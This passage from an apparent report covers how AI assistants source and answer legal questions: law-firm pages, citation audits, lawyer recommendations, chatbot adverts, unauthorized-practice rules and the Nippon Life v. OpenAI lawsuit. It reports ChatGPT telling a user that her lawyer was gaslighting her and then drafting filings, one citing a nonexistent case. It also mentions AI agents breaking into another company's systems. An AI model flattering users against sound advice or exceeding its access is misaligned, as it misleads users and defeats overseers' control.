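Nobody seems to have counted how often firm pages omit free help, self-help forms or the option of doing nothing, and Cook didn't check for it. The second step of the argument therefore rests on incentives rather than measurement. A firm that sends readers to a free scheme loses some of them as clients, but many lawyers do mention free help, out of professional duty or because they don't want small cases.

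Firm pages can also be more complete than official ones. Cook found that firms often had the correct answer and gave more detail than the pages the AI Overview cited. Cook's clients are law firms, so Cook also has an interest in this finding, but it is plausible. A court can publish its forms and fees, but it usually can't advise one side on tactics. A local lawyer may know that a particular court wants three copies of a form, or that judges there expect photographs.

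Sometimes a law firm's financial interest helps the reader. A firm that takes a share of any compensation gains by telling injured people about claims they didn't know they had, while an insurer gains if they never find out. An assistant that ignored every claimant firm and relied on insurers' pages would leave out the more useful information.

An assistant can also do harm by talking people out of good claims. *AI Search Visibility for Law Firms* cites two figures from Clio's 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults. Among those who had used AI for a legal question, 28% said it directed them to contact a lawyer, and 12% said it convinced them their problem wasn't worth pursuing. Clio does not state how many people answered these questions. Some of the 12% may have received good advice, but others may have given up money they were owed. If an assistant mentions doing nothing as an option, it should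 also explain the consequences.

### What a summary hides

People adjust for a source's motives when they know them. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific studies less credible after learning that the studies were privately funded. A visitor to a law firm's website gets the same kind of warning from the logo, the phone number and the "free consultation" button.

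An AI answer removes most of these signs. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's AI Overviews with its ordinary results on 11,500 queries. Overviews drew on about nine sources on average but showed only three unless the reader clicked to see the rest. Cook also describes the choice between competing sources as largely invisible to a prospective client.

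The text of an answer seldom helps readers judge its source either. Seo and colleagues asked ten models how much vitamin A is in a gram of fish oil, and all ten reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs, but a reader would have had to open the links to tell the difference.

When an assistant removes the signs of a law firm's interest from its summary of the firm's page, it may also remove the sales talk. If it keeps the two sentences that state the rule and drops the paragraph about the value of hiring a lawyer, the reader gets a more neutral text than the firm published. In Cook's review, AI Overviews tended to cite pages that answered directly over pages that opened with marketing. But if the page doesn't mention that a free scheme exists, a summary based only on that page will also leave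 it out, even though the summary looks neutral.

A second source can fill the gap, and most assistants read several, but the result depends on which ones they read and how they weigh them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. Law firms' articles on a common problem often resemble one another, so ten of them could outweigh one court page even if all ten repeated the same mistake.

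An assistant can therefore still use law firms' pages for facts that anyone can look up, such as the number of a statute. But it has good reason to check other sources before repeating a firm's view on whether the reader needs a lawyer, how urgent the matter is, what a claim is worth or what the alternatives are.

### What AI answers cite

How much this matters depends on how often assistants rely on such pages. In the largest independent count, Seo and colleagues put 11,200 questions to ten models in March and April 2026 and classified the publishers behind 761,495 citations. The questions came from 28 Stack Exchange communities covering law, medicine, personal finance, programming and many other subjects.

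| Type of publisher | All ten models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' blogs and social media | 29.2% | 5.3% | 34.5% |
| Companies | 21.1% | 21.2% | 20.7% |
| Governments, universities and non-profits | 17.5% | 41.8% | 11.8% |
| Wikis and forums | 13.5% | 7.3% | 12.8% |
| News | 9.9% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| Research papers | 8.8% | 17.6% | 10.1% |

Newer models have replaced both models in the table, so these differences may no longer hold. The company share is more informative because it was between 19% and 24% for all ten models, while the share of official sources varied more than threefold. Switching assistants could have given a user more official sources, but hardly fewer company pages.

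In this data, an assistant that looked only for sales language would miss most pages from publishers with something to sell. The researchers also classified each page by its main purpose, and only 2.5% of all citations went to mainly promotional pages. Even if companies published all of those pages, at least 88% of the citations to company pages went to pages with another main purpose, such as informing or instructing.

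For medicine, law and finance together, 38.3% of citations went to a type of publisher that the specialists considered unsuitable, compared with 21.1% for other subjects. This rate depends on the type of publisher, not the accuracy of the page, so a correct and current article by a housing lawyer counts as unsuitable. Seo and colleagues don't give a separate figure for law, but their published data includes 79,881 citations to pages on legal topics, so someone could calculate one.

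Other audits suggest that AI search uses official sources less than ordinary search does. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini were significantly less likely than Google's ordinary results to draw on government and educational institutions. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) found that, on average, 53% of the domains an AI Overview used were not in the top ten ordinary results, and 27% were not in the top hundred. An AI Overview may therefore leave out a legal aid site that ranks first in the ordinary results.

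The mix of sources depends heavily on the question, so averages over many subjects may not hold for law. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, asked one model with web search to recommend local services. Government sites received 36% of its citations when it recommended nursing homes, but 0.3% when it recommended doctors. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) found that 75.2% of citations in answers to questions about brands went to commercial sites other than the brand's own.

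### Figures for law, mostly from sellers

Most figures specific to law come from businesses that sell marketing to law firms. *AI Search Visibility for Law Firms* states that all of them do. Its author consults in the same field, but the claim is easy to check against the published figures.

Estimates of how often a legal search produces an AI Overview differ by a factor of almost nine. DNHQ found one for 48.8% of 6,466 Australian legal searches. 5WPR's *Legal AI Visibility Index 2026* (2026), from a public relations firm that sells AI visibility audits to law firms, reports 4 out of 72, or 5.6%. A third, widely repeated figure, 23.6%, comes from a report based on 50 to 100 unpublished questions. The countries and questions differ, so all three figures could be accurate, but none describes legal searches in general.

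DNHQ's data on sources is the most detailed for law, and it looks reassuring. In Australian AI Overviews on legal searches, 8.4% of citations went to five public sites: three state legal aid bodies, the Federal Circuit and Family Court, and the government's Family Relationships service. Reddit received 2.2%, and the most-cited private law firm, in thirteenth place, received 0.6%. DNHQ concludes that legal AI in Australia relies by default on free public information rather than on the legal profession.

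The numbers don't support that conclusion, because they compare the combined share of five public sites with the shares of individual firms. The ten most-cited sites received only about 19% of all citations. Most of the other 81% is unaccounted for, and much of it may have gone to law firms. Fifty firms with 0.2% each would together have a larger share than the public sites. DNHQ also has an interest in the finding, since a law firm that believes it is invisible to AI is more likely to pay for help. The counts may well be right, and they do show that legal aid bodies can get an AI search engine to cite them often.

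Nobody seems to have published an example of a wrong rule in an AI answer that they traced to a law firm's page. Such errors may be rare, or nobody may have looked for them. The professional research tools in the Stanford audit did not search law firms' marketing pages. Seo and colleagues checked whether answers matched their sources, but did not check whether the sources stated the law correctly.

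The nearest example is again from Which?, whose researchers asked the tools about compensation for delayed and cancelled flights. All of them suggested that passengers qualify only if the airline was at fault. In fact, an airline that blames extraordinary circumstances has to prove them, and may still owe compensation if it could reasonably have got the passenger there on time. The experts found the answers "overly airline-friendly". The slant could have come from airlines' websites, but it could equally have come from a model simplifying a complicated rule, so an answer that favours one side does not prove that its source did. Business Companion (2025) reported that, in the same test, Copilot made an error in passengers' favour by telling them that they are always entitled to a full refund.

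### Writing pages for AI to cite

Law firms have begun to write web pages with AI systems in mind, which marketers call generative engine optimization. ABA Journal's *Move Over, SEO* collects typical advice. Firms should write an article on each question their clients ask, with the question as the headline and a short summary that answers it at once. They should also add FAQs and give a price range for common work such as a divorce. One marketer told the ABA Journal that nearly a dozen small firms had gained leads and clients through AI searches in the previous month.

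Much of this would make legal pages better, since a worried tenant also benefits from a direct answer and a price. DNHQ likewise tells firms to include real dates, jurisdictions and sums of money. But it also tells them to "strip out the disclaimers" that push the answer down the page. Some disclaimers are useless, but others limit the rule to New South Wales, or to tenancies that began after a certain date. Cook warns that AI summaries may already omit conditions, exceptions and limits of jurisdiction. If the firm has removed them too, the assistant can't recover them from the page.

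The evidence that the techniques work is weaker than their sellers suggest. Cook found that AI Overviews cited pages with a direct opening more often. An article in LegalReader by a legal marketer turns this into a flat rule that pages opening with the answer get cited and those opening with marketing get skipped. Cook's sample of fifty websites can't support that rule.

A much larger test, *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026), separates the effect of a page's features from the popularity of its website. It collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. Across different websites, pages with an FAQ block received 18.1% more citations, but the advantage disappeared when comparing pages of the same website. Popular websites use FAQ blocks more often, and assistants cite those websites more for other reasons. Summary boxes and machine-readable labels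 made no reliable difference either.

Among pages of the same website, a page whose best paragraph matched the question more closely by one standard deviation received 15.5% more citations. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved, and that search looked for text close in meaning to the queries the model had written. But all the measured page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a website, compared with 32% for what its search retrieved. The questions were about home internet and business software, and the models were small, so the percentages may not apply to law.

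The way AI assistants select sources probably favours whoever writes in the user's words. A firm can publish a page called "Can my landlord keep my deposit after 45 days?", while the court's page on the same problem may have the title of a form. A court or legal aid body can easily put the tenant's question at the top of its own page too. Firms also can't count on a lasting advantage, since AI Overviews chose noticeably different sources when Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice.

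### How an assistant should use a firm page

A law firm's page is a good place to start. It often names the statute, uses the local term for the problem and mentions exceptions that a general search would miss. As with any guide, the assistant should check consequential claims against the law itself. If it can't find the law, it should look for a source with no stake in what the reader does, and look harder when the firm's interest bears on the claim.

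| Claim on a firm page | Does the interest bear on it? | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Section 12 gives you 30 days" | Very little | Look up the section and cite it |
| "This court wants three copies" | Very little | Check the court's website; if it has nothing, attribute the claim to the firm |
| "Cases like yours settle for £10,000" | Strongly | Look for official figures or published awards; otherwise leave the sum out |
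| "You need a lawyer for this" | Strongly | Find out whether people can do it themselves and who helps for free |

The same approach works for the other kinds of interest. An assistant can rely on a tax office for its forms and payment options, but should consult the legislation, or a guide from a tribunal or independent adviser, for ways to challenge a bill. When it uses a page written for landlords, it should check what the tenant's side publishes on the same point. If a company sells a form, the assistant should search for the official version before linking to the paid one. If it mentions both, it should put the free one first and explain the difference.

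Sometimes no better source is available, because judgments are behind a paywall or only one local firm has written about a city's new rent rule. The assistant should still give the information and name the interest in the same sentence, as in "According to a law firm that represents landlords, the new rule doesn't cover lodgers. I couldn't find this on an official page." The reader can then weigh the claim as they would on the firm's own website. A general warning that sources may be biased would not help, because the reader wouldn't know which claim to doubt or which way it might be slanted.

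Whenever an answer relies on a law firm's page for what to do next, the assistant should also check for free help, which the firm has the least reason to mention, and include any it finds. It has to name a specific service, such as the dispute service of the scheme that holds the deposit, or an advice line that covers the user's area and type of problem. If it only suggests "seek free legal advice", the tenant has to search again and may find more law firms' pages.

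This caution about sources should not lead the assistant to advise people against using lawyers. Free services have limits on income, subject and time, and some problems, such as a contested eviction hearing next week, call for a lawyer if the person can get one. If a firm's page tells a tenant with a hearing date to get representation, that advice is probably right even though the firm gains from it. The assistant should pass it on, explain why representation matters at that stage, and mention any free duty scheme at the court alongside the option of paying for a lawyer.

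## Recommending lawyers and carrying adverts

A tenant who decides to hire a lawyer may well ask the assistant which one to choose. The assistant can check a firm's statement about a deposit deadline against the statute, but no authoritative text establishes which housing solicitor in Leeds is best. Most of the evidence comes from firms' own websites, customer reviews, and directories that often earn money from the lawyers they list. Any firm the assistant names may also gain a client from the answer.

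An assistant can look up some facts about lawyers and firms, even though it can't establish who is best. A regulator's register shows whether a lawyer may practise, and the regulator's published decisions show some of the penalties it has imposed. An assistant can also find out whether a firm is still open and whether it takes legally aided clients.

### Three towns in England

In September 2026 the charity Blind Justice UK published *AI's Blind Spot*, a report on whether chatbots make these checks. Its founder, Edward Romain, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about conveyancers, who do the legal work when people buy or sell a home. The journalist Jacqueline So (2026), in *UK justice charity warns against taking AI’s advice on law firms*, summarises the results from the Law Society Gazette's coverage:

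- **Doncaster.** Romain asked for the top conveyancing solicitors. All three chatbots put the same firm first, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, had penalised it.
- **Maidenhead.** Romain asked for the leading conveyancing solicitor. Claude suggested a firm that the SRA had forced to close seven months earlier.
- **Norwich.** Romain asked whether a particular firm was a good choice. None of the chatbots mentioned its fine for failing to replace client money.

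Client money is money a solicitor holds for a client. In a house purchase it can be the whole price of the home, so a buyer would want to know about the Norwich fine.

The chatbots drew on Google listings and review sites but not on regulatory decisions. They mentioned the SRA mostly to repeat the "SRA-regulated" badge that review sites show as a mark of standing. Nearly every solicitors' firm can display that badge, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. The chatbots looked up disciplinary history only when Romain asked for it, which few home buyers would think to do.

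Questions about three towns can't show how often this happens. Romain also named the Norwich firm himself, so that question tested only whether a chatbot would mention a known fine unprompted. So doesn't report what the Doncaster firm had done, and a penalty for late paperwork would matter less to a buyer than missing client money. Blind Justice was already campaigning for the SRA to publish more. The Law Gazette reports that the charity had released figures on thousands of cases that the SRA closed at the assessment stage without publishing the reasons. The new findings support that campaign, but anyone can check them by asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers with the SRA's records.

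The charity wants the SRA to publish its sanctions as open, machine-readable data and to stop removing decisions after three years. It wants review sites to add SRA decisions to firms' profiles. It also asks AI developers to train chatbots to check the SRA's register and tell users if the regulator has penalised or closed a firm.

Better data would probably help. The model that Ibrahim and Zaki tested cited government sites far more often for nursing homes than for doctors, perhaps because the US government publishes ratings of nursing homes. But developers don't have to wait for the SRA, since the chatbots could already find the disciplinary information.

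An assistant needs to check the register carefully. One SRA decision from September 2024 lists both the solicitor's firm at the time of the events and the solicitor's firm when the SRA published the decision, each with its own ID number. An assistant that matches names carelessly could blame the second firm for something that happened at the first. The SRA also warns about scammers who use the names of genuine solicitors, so the assistant should take a firm's contact details from the register rather than from whichever page it found first.

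A clean disciplinary record is weak evidence of good work, because the regulator may have removed an old decision or closed a complaint without publishing anything. It is more accurate for the assistant to say "On this date, I found no published decisions" than "This firm has a clean record."

### Two counts of where recommendations come from

Two marketing companies have counted the websites that AI assistants cite when people ask for a lawyer. Taqtics, an agency that sells marketing to law firms, did the smaller count, which one of its employees describes in IPS News' *Two Thirds of the Time, an AI Assistant Cites the Party Selling*. Custom Legal Marketing did the larger one and published it under the name of its software, CLM Sequoia, as *ChatGPT, Claude, and Google AI Mode Rarely Recommend the Same Law Firms*.

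| | Taqtics | Custom Legal Marketing |
|---|---|---|
| When | June 2026 | 28 and 29 July 2026 |
| Questions | 26 searches in 8 US metropolitan areas | 3,200 questions, covering 100 US cities and 32 areas of law, put to each of 3 assistants |
| Citations | 236 | 107,716 |
| Citations to law firms' own sites | 67% | 71,701 (66.6%) |

Both companies benefit if law firms worry about how they appear in AI answers. Custom Legal Marketing tells firms that their best route to clients from ChatGPT is "answer engine optimization", which it sells (Bland, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Will Not Allow Law Firms for Now*). The larger count still deserves some weight because it comes with an explanation of its method and a list of its limits.

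The close match between the two percentages is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two-thirds figure mostly reflects Google AI Mode's citations. Google AI Mode, a chat-style version of Google search, gave 20.6 citations per answer, while ChatGPT and Claude each gave about 7 or fewer, so it supplied roughly 61% of the larger count. The Taqtics article doesn't name the assistants it tested.

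Custom Legal Marketing used variations on "recommend a personal injury lawyer in Orlando", and Taqtics used searches typical of people who need a lawyer, so neither count shows what assistants cite when people ask about the law. A high share for law firms is unsurprising in these counts, because a firm's own website is the natural source for what the firm does and where its office is. Someone who asks how long a landlord can keep a deposit may get a very different mix of sources. In the count by Seo and colleagues, which covered many subjects, companies of all kinds received only about a fifth of citations. Quoting the two-thirds figure as the share of legal information that comes from law firms would be a mistake.

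The larger count better shows how little the assistants agree. The three assistants cited 19,692 different firms, but only 578 (2.9%) appeared in the answers of all three. On 2,566 questions, every assistant cited at least one firm, and all three put the same firm first on only 24 of them. CLM Sequoia asked each assistant each question once and warns that some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs. Either way, the firm a user sees first depends heavily on which assistant they opened, or perhaps on when they asked.

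The assistants also relied on different directories. Avvo appeared in 87.1% of Claude's answers and 5.4% of Google AI Mode's, while Super Lawyers appeared in 62.8% of Google AI Mode's and none of Claude's. An assistant that names a "top" firm may therefore be repeating one directory's ranking, shaped by that directory's methods and commercial ties, without telling the user.

Even when assistants agree on a firm, that isn't good evidence of its quality. All three cited at least one firm in common in 32.0% of questions about car accident lawyers, but in none about estate planning attorneys. The 578 firms that all three cited appeared in 3.9 cities on average, compared with 1.4 for other firms. Large firms that advertise widely probably have more pages for an assistant to find, and a good local solicitor may have hardly any.

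### Adverts in chatbots

Nobody pays for the citations in these counts, but some assistants now also carry paid adverts. ChatGPT has carried them in the United States since February 2026. LawLytics (2026), a marketing company for law firms, describes the adverts as labelled cards below the answer, shown only to adults on the Free and Go plans. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, ChatGPT chooses them by the topic of the current conversation rather than from past chats or memories. OpenAI states in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that adverts don't change the answers.

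OpenAI has changed its rules on legal adverts repeatedly. In June 2026 it explicitly banned adverts for legal services. On 31 August it allowed them in the United States if the advertiser was licensed to practise "in the jurisdiction where the ad is shown", according to the new text quoted in WEBRIS's *ChatGPT Ads Open to Law Firms* (2026). Articles written before that date, including several guides for lawyers, still describe the ban.

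The current version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) dates from 20 November. It permits adverts for legal advice and representation from licensed professionals in the United States, and OpenAI may ask for proof of a licence or good standing. It prohibits adverts for legal services everywhere else. OpenAI announced in May that it planned to bring adverts to the UK and four other countries, so a tenant in Leeds may see adverts in ChatGPT but should not see one for a solicitor.

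The November text omits the August condition about where the ad is shown. Other parts of the policy require advertisers to hold the necessary licences and obey the law in the places they target, which probably still prevents a Florida lawyer from advertising for cases in Ohio. But without an explicit condition, a user can't assume that an advertised lawyer may act in their state.

OpenAI also bars all adverts from some conversations involving personal vulnerability, and its examples include "urgent legal jeopardy", housing instability, relationship distress and serious financial hardship. A tenant with an eviction hearing next week should therefore see no adverts, though one arguing over a deposit might. The decision depends on the content and context of the conversation, and a passing mention of a hardship doesn't necessarily rule out adverts. The policy gives no figures on how often the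 system judges this correctly.

In the conversations that remain, adverts can appear beside the questions on which a law firm is least neutral. Advertisers on ChatGPT describe suitable conversations in plain language instead of buying keywords. WEBRIS, an agency that runs campaigns for law firms, suggests that personal injury firms describe conversations such as "Do I need a lawyer if I wasn't hurt badly." The answer is sometimes no, so a user could read in ChatGPT's reply that they don't need a lawyer and find an advert for one directly below it.

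OpenAI currently prohibits adverts from government bodies, including information about government services. A court therefore can't pay to promote its free self-help centre below an answer about small claims, though a private firm can pay to advertise there. OpenAI also requires businesses that pass users on to other providers to disclose clearly, before they collect personal information, that another business will provide the service. The policy is unclear on whether such a business may advertise on behalf of lawyers if it has no licence of its own.

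ChatGPT carries adverts, and Search Engine Journal reports that Google's AI Mode does too. Tokmakov (2026), in *AI Citations vs Sponsored Results*, writes that Google's AI Overviews and Microsoft's Copilot accept legal adverts from verified advertisers, and that Anthropic's Claude refuses advertising. Tokmakov is a Californian lawyer who sells advice on these rules. His guide dates from April and describes a ban on legal adverts in ChatGPT that has since ended.

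### How far the US rules on lawyers reach

American rules on legal advertising mostly bind the lawyer rather than the company that runs the assistant. Model Rule 7.1, the American Bar Association's ban on misleading communications, covers a lawyer's advert and the page it leads to. It also covers a firm's page that an assistant cites without being paid to, although the citation itself is not an advert.

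Rule 7.2 matters most for recommendations. It allows lawyers to pay the ordinary cost of an advert but, with narrow exceptions, bars them from giving anyone anything of value for recommending their services. Tokmakov concludes that an assistant that recommends a particular firm for a fee "crosses every line at once". Strictly, only the lawyer who pays breaks the rule, but an assistant can hardly run such a scheme without willing lawyers.

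Payment for leads falls between an advert and a recommendation. The Bar Association's official comment on Rule 7.2 lets lawyers buy leads from a company, provided the company doesn't recommend them or give the impression that it has analysed a person's legal problem to choose the lawyer. This condition is difficult for an AI assistant to meet. If it reads a user's account of a car accident and then names a lawyer who pays for leads, most users would reasonably think that it chose the lawyer to suit their case, so a labelled advert outside the answer is much easier to defend.

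Model Rule 7.3 restricts lawyers from seeking clients for financial gain through live, person-to-person contact. Tokmakov argues that an advert targeted at a user's specific problem can come close to this kind of contact. LawLytics thinks adverts in chatbots are closer to targeted solicitation than ordinary search adverts, but reports that no state bar has formally addressed the question. The official comment on Rule 7.3 excludes written messages that people can easily ignore, so a card below an answer probably falls outside the Model Rule, though a state's version may differ.

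The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, advises that paid content that looks like ordinary content needs a clear and conspicuous disclosure. This guidance isn't limited to lawyers. If an assistant listed a sponsored firm among its other suggestions, in the same type, the firm would need a label that users could hardly miss.

### Answering "who should I hire?"

Developers have little official guidance on recommending lawyers. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* lists directing users to regulated or specialist help as one of the areas where user protection is weakest. If an assistant avoided the problem by refusing to name any lawyers, the user would probably turn to a search engine and find much the same firms without any checks.

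A workable rule is for the assistant to check the regulator's register before naming a firm, say how it found the firms it names, include legal aid and bar referral services, and label any paid content.

The assistant should check the register whether or not the user asks, including when the user already has a firm in mind. It should leave out a closed firm, or tell the user that it has closed if they asked about it by name. If there is a published penalty, the assistant should give its date, reason and outcome so that the user can decide how much it matters. US states license individual lawyers rather than firms, so there the assistant should check the lawyer who would handle the case, in the state whose law governs the problem. If it can't reach the register, it should link to it and tell the user that it hasn't checked.

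An assistant seldom has the evidence to call a law firm "top" or "best", but it can describe how it chose the firms it lists: "These three firms in Doncaster list conveyancing on their own websites. All three were on the SRA's register on 3 November, and I found no published decisions against them. I can't tell which does the best work, and they are in no particular order." If the list came from a directory or customer reviews, the assistant should name the directory or review site. It can also suggest asking each firm for a written quote and the name of the person who would do the work, to help the user compare firms on facts.

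The assistant should list free help first when the user might qualify for it. In the United States, it should name the legal aid organisation that covers the user's area, and the state or local bar association's referral service for people who don't qualify. Some referral services have a financial interest because they charge lawyers a fee or take a share of what they earn, and Rule 7.2 allows lawyers to pay the usual charges of approved services. But referral services usually have entry requirements for lawyers, which a web search does not. The assistant can leave out legal aid for a home purchase, where it is rarely available.

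If a developer earns money when a user contacts a firm, the assistant should disclose this next to the firm's name, before it asks for the user's details. It should also offer an alternative that earns the developer nothing. The developer should clearly label separate adverts, and the assistant should not treat an advertised firm as vetted. According to OpenAI, users can share an advert with ChatGPT and ask about it. If the advert is for a lawyer, the assistant should first say that the placement is paid, then give the results of the same register check it would run on any other firm.

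## Legal information, legal advice and the rules on unauthorized practice

An assistant may send someone to a lawyer because its developer fears that a direct answer would break the law. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) explains that every US jurisdiction restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers. The rules on unauthorized practice of law (UPL) generally let everyone else give legal information but not legal advice. An assistant needs a person's location and the relevant dates to give a correct answer, and a developer might reasonably worry that using them turns information into advice.

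### Where information ends and advice begins

Legal information is a statement of what the law is or how a procedure works, and is the same for anyone asking about that place and time. Legal advice is an opinion on how the law applies to one person's facts, or a recommendation about what that person should do. These are working definitions. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for US regulators, points out that there is no universally accepted definition of "the practice of law" and calls the line between information and advice "notoriously blurry".

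Suppose a tenant in Los Angeles receives eviction papers in person on Monday 9 November 2026. California gives the tenant ten days to file an answer with the court, not counting weekends and court holidays.

| What the assistant writes | Usual classification | What the assistant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "In California, tenants usually have 10 court days to answer." | Information | Look up the rule |
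| "If someone handed you the papers on 9 November, your last day is 24 November." | Disputed | Count the days, leaving out the holiday on 11 November |
| "Your best defence is that the notice demanded more rent than you owed." | Advice | Judge which defence fits the facts |
| A finished answer for the court that raises this defence | Legal practice in most states | Choose the facts, the defence and the words |

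To count the days, the assistant has to decide that the ten-day rule covers this tenant and that the way the papers arrived doesn't change the count, so the task is more than arithmetic, even though it has only one right result once the facts are clear. Leaving the count to the tenant is also risky. Someone who counts ten calendar days gets 19 November, and someone who finds a page written before 2025, when the limit was five court days, gets 17 November. A tenant who acts on either date will answer in time, but one who first asks on 20 November may conclude that it is too late and not answer at all.

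Choosing a defence takes judgement, because the tenant may have several and some may conflict. An assistant can help without choosing by listing the defences on the court's answer form, explaining which facts each one requires, and asking the tenant which of those facts are true. Similarly, when helping with the filing, putting the tenant's own words into the official form is different from composing an argument for the tenant.

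Some legal tests would classify far more as advice. Since 1933, Illinois courts have defined the practice of law to include "all advice to clients" and the preparation of all kinds of legal documents. Pierga applies a Minnesota test from 1980, under which a lawyer takes on a client by giving legal advice that a reasonable person would rely on. That test concerns actual lawyers, and it doesn't separate the rows of the table well, because a tenant probably relies on a bare deadline at least as much as on a suggested defence.

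### What a court clerk may say

Courts have dealt with this problem for decades because people without lawyers ask court staff what to do. California's standard notice for clerks' offices says that staff can explain what a court requires, provide forms and usually answer questions about court deadlines. They can't tell people whether to bring a case, what words to use in their papers or what the judge is likely to decide.

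Court clerks routinely give information about local law. A clerk in Los Angeles states California's rule without asking which state the tenant means, and nobody regards that as advice. An assistant that asks "Which state is the flat in?" is only getting information the clerk already has from working in a California court.

Florida's rule for family court self-help staff, Rule 12.750, is harder to reconcile with a good answer. Staff may give people the citation of a statute but may not advise them whether it applies to their situation. Applicability is one of the conditions for legal warrant, so staff can give someone a real, current and binding source and still not be allowed to say whether it answers the question.

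Restrictions on court staff also exist to stop them from helping a landlord or tenant win, because the court has to be fair to both. An assistant has no such duty of neutrality, so a ban on clerks saying something doesn't make it unauthorized practice for an assistant to say it. If a clerk may say something, it is probably safe for an assistant to say it too.

Some courts already run software that uses a person's own facts, as Alaska's probate assistant does. Bednarz and colleagues report that use of a traffic assistance tool at the Los Angeles Superior Court more than tripled after the court redesigned it to look up the user's citation and show the options for that case. A family law chatbot that had no access to the facts of a case was 60% accurate, too low for the court to release it. The traffic figure measures use rather than correctness, and family law is harder than traffic fines,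 so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Whether the rules make answers worse

The worry that UPL rules harm the people they are meant to protect can be set out as an argument:

1. Giving legal advice means applying the law to a particular person's facts, and only lawyers may do it.
2. A correct answer about a deadline, right or remedy depends on the person's place and dates.
3. An assistant that uses the person's place and dates is applying the law to that person's facts.
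4. A cautious developer will therefore make the assistant leave them out, and its generic answers will be more likely to mislead.

The third step draws its conclusion about place too quickly. Knowing that a home is in California tells the assistant which rule to state, and that rule is the same for every tenant there. A person who opens the California page of a legal aid website makes the same selection, and that doesn't turn the page into advice. A developer can safely let an assistant ask about location, whatever the developer decides about harder questions.

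The step is more convincing about dates. In the earlier example of two English tenants with identical eviction notices, the assistant could not say which version of the law governed each tenant without applying the transitional rules to the dates in their papers. In the United States, applying them would be close to legal advice on any definition. The assistant could instead state both rules with the condition for each ("if the landlord applied to the court by 31 July…") and let the tenant work out which one applies. This works when there are only two or three possibilities and the tenant has the court papers to hand, but it works badly when the person has to interpret a legal term to know which rule applies.

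Specific answers can also be worse than generic ones. If an assistant miscounts the days, "your last day is 24 November" does more damage than "deadlines are short, so call the court today", because the tenant has no reason to check a date that looks final. The argument for specific answers therefore holds only if the assistant is fairly accurate, and the error rates in earlier sections show that its accuracy depends on giving it the right text.

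It is unclear whether these rules really restrain developers. Bednarz and colleagues write that founders of legal technology companies limit their tools because they fear enforcement, and they quote a group of court administrators who say much the same. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by comparing the answers tools give in states with strict and lenient rules. General chatbots don't appear to be very inhibited, since people use them to draft whole court filings. If so, the rules mainly restrain legal aid organisations and small companies, whose tools a lawyer often oversees, while the public uses chatbots without that oversight.

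### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In a pending case, a court in Illinois may decide whether a general chatbot can break these rules. In its complaint of 4 March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence through ChatGPT. The facts below are Nippon Life's allegations unless a court has ruled on them.

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon Life through her employer. She sued when the insurer stopped her benefits, then settled in January 2024, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring the same claim again. A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen it. The lawyer replied that she had signed a release and that the case was closed. She uploaded the reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and ChatGPT said she was. She dismissed her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the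 settlement.

ChatGPT drafted a motion to reopen the case under Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The court denied it on 13 February 2025, finding that her second thoughts were not a valid reason to reopen the case. By then she had begun another lawsuit, to which she later added Nippon Life. The insurer counts 44 motions and similar papers in the new case, plus 14 requests for the court to take notice of supposed facts, and says ChatGPT helped write all of them.

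One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* as a 2013 decision of a federal court in South Carolina, but no such decision exists. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a case called *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011, and it concerned an arbitration clause, as the filing said. ChatGPT may have attributed a real decision to the wrong court, state and year.

Nippon Life claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement agreement, aided her abuse of the court process, and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order that OpenAI stop practising law in Illinois. The National Law Review points out that the claim about abuse of process doesn't require the court to decide whether an AI system can practise law.

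Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, identifies two Illinois statutes that could apply. Nippon Life relies on the nineteenth-century Attorney Act, which forbids any "person" to practise law without a licence. Oddly, it did not plead the statute Kalish considers the obvious fit, the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, which bars corporations from providing legal services to customers.

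That choice gives OpenAI a line of defense. In May 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill to use, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, that the judge in her cases was the right person to deal with bad arguments, and that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. It said that a system that predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract.

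Nippon Life replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its tools. It argued that the way OpenAI trained the model showed the necessary intent, and alleged that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. Later it pointed the court to OpenAI's report on an incident in which AI agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" and willing to go to extreme lengths, which Nippon Life says is inconsistent with their being mere word predictors.

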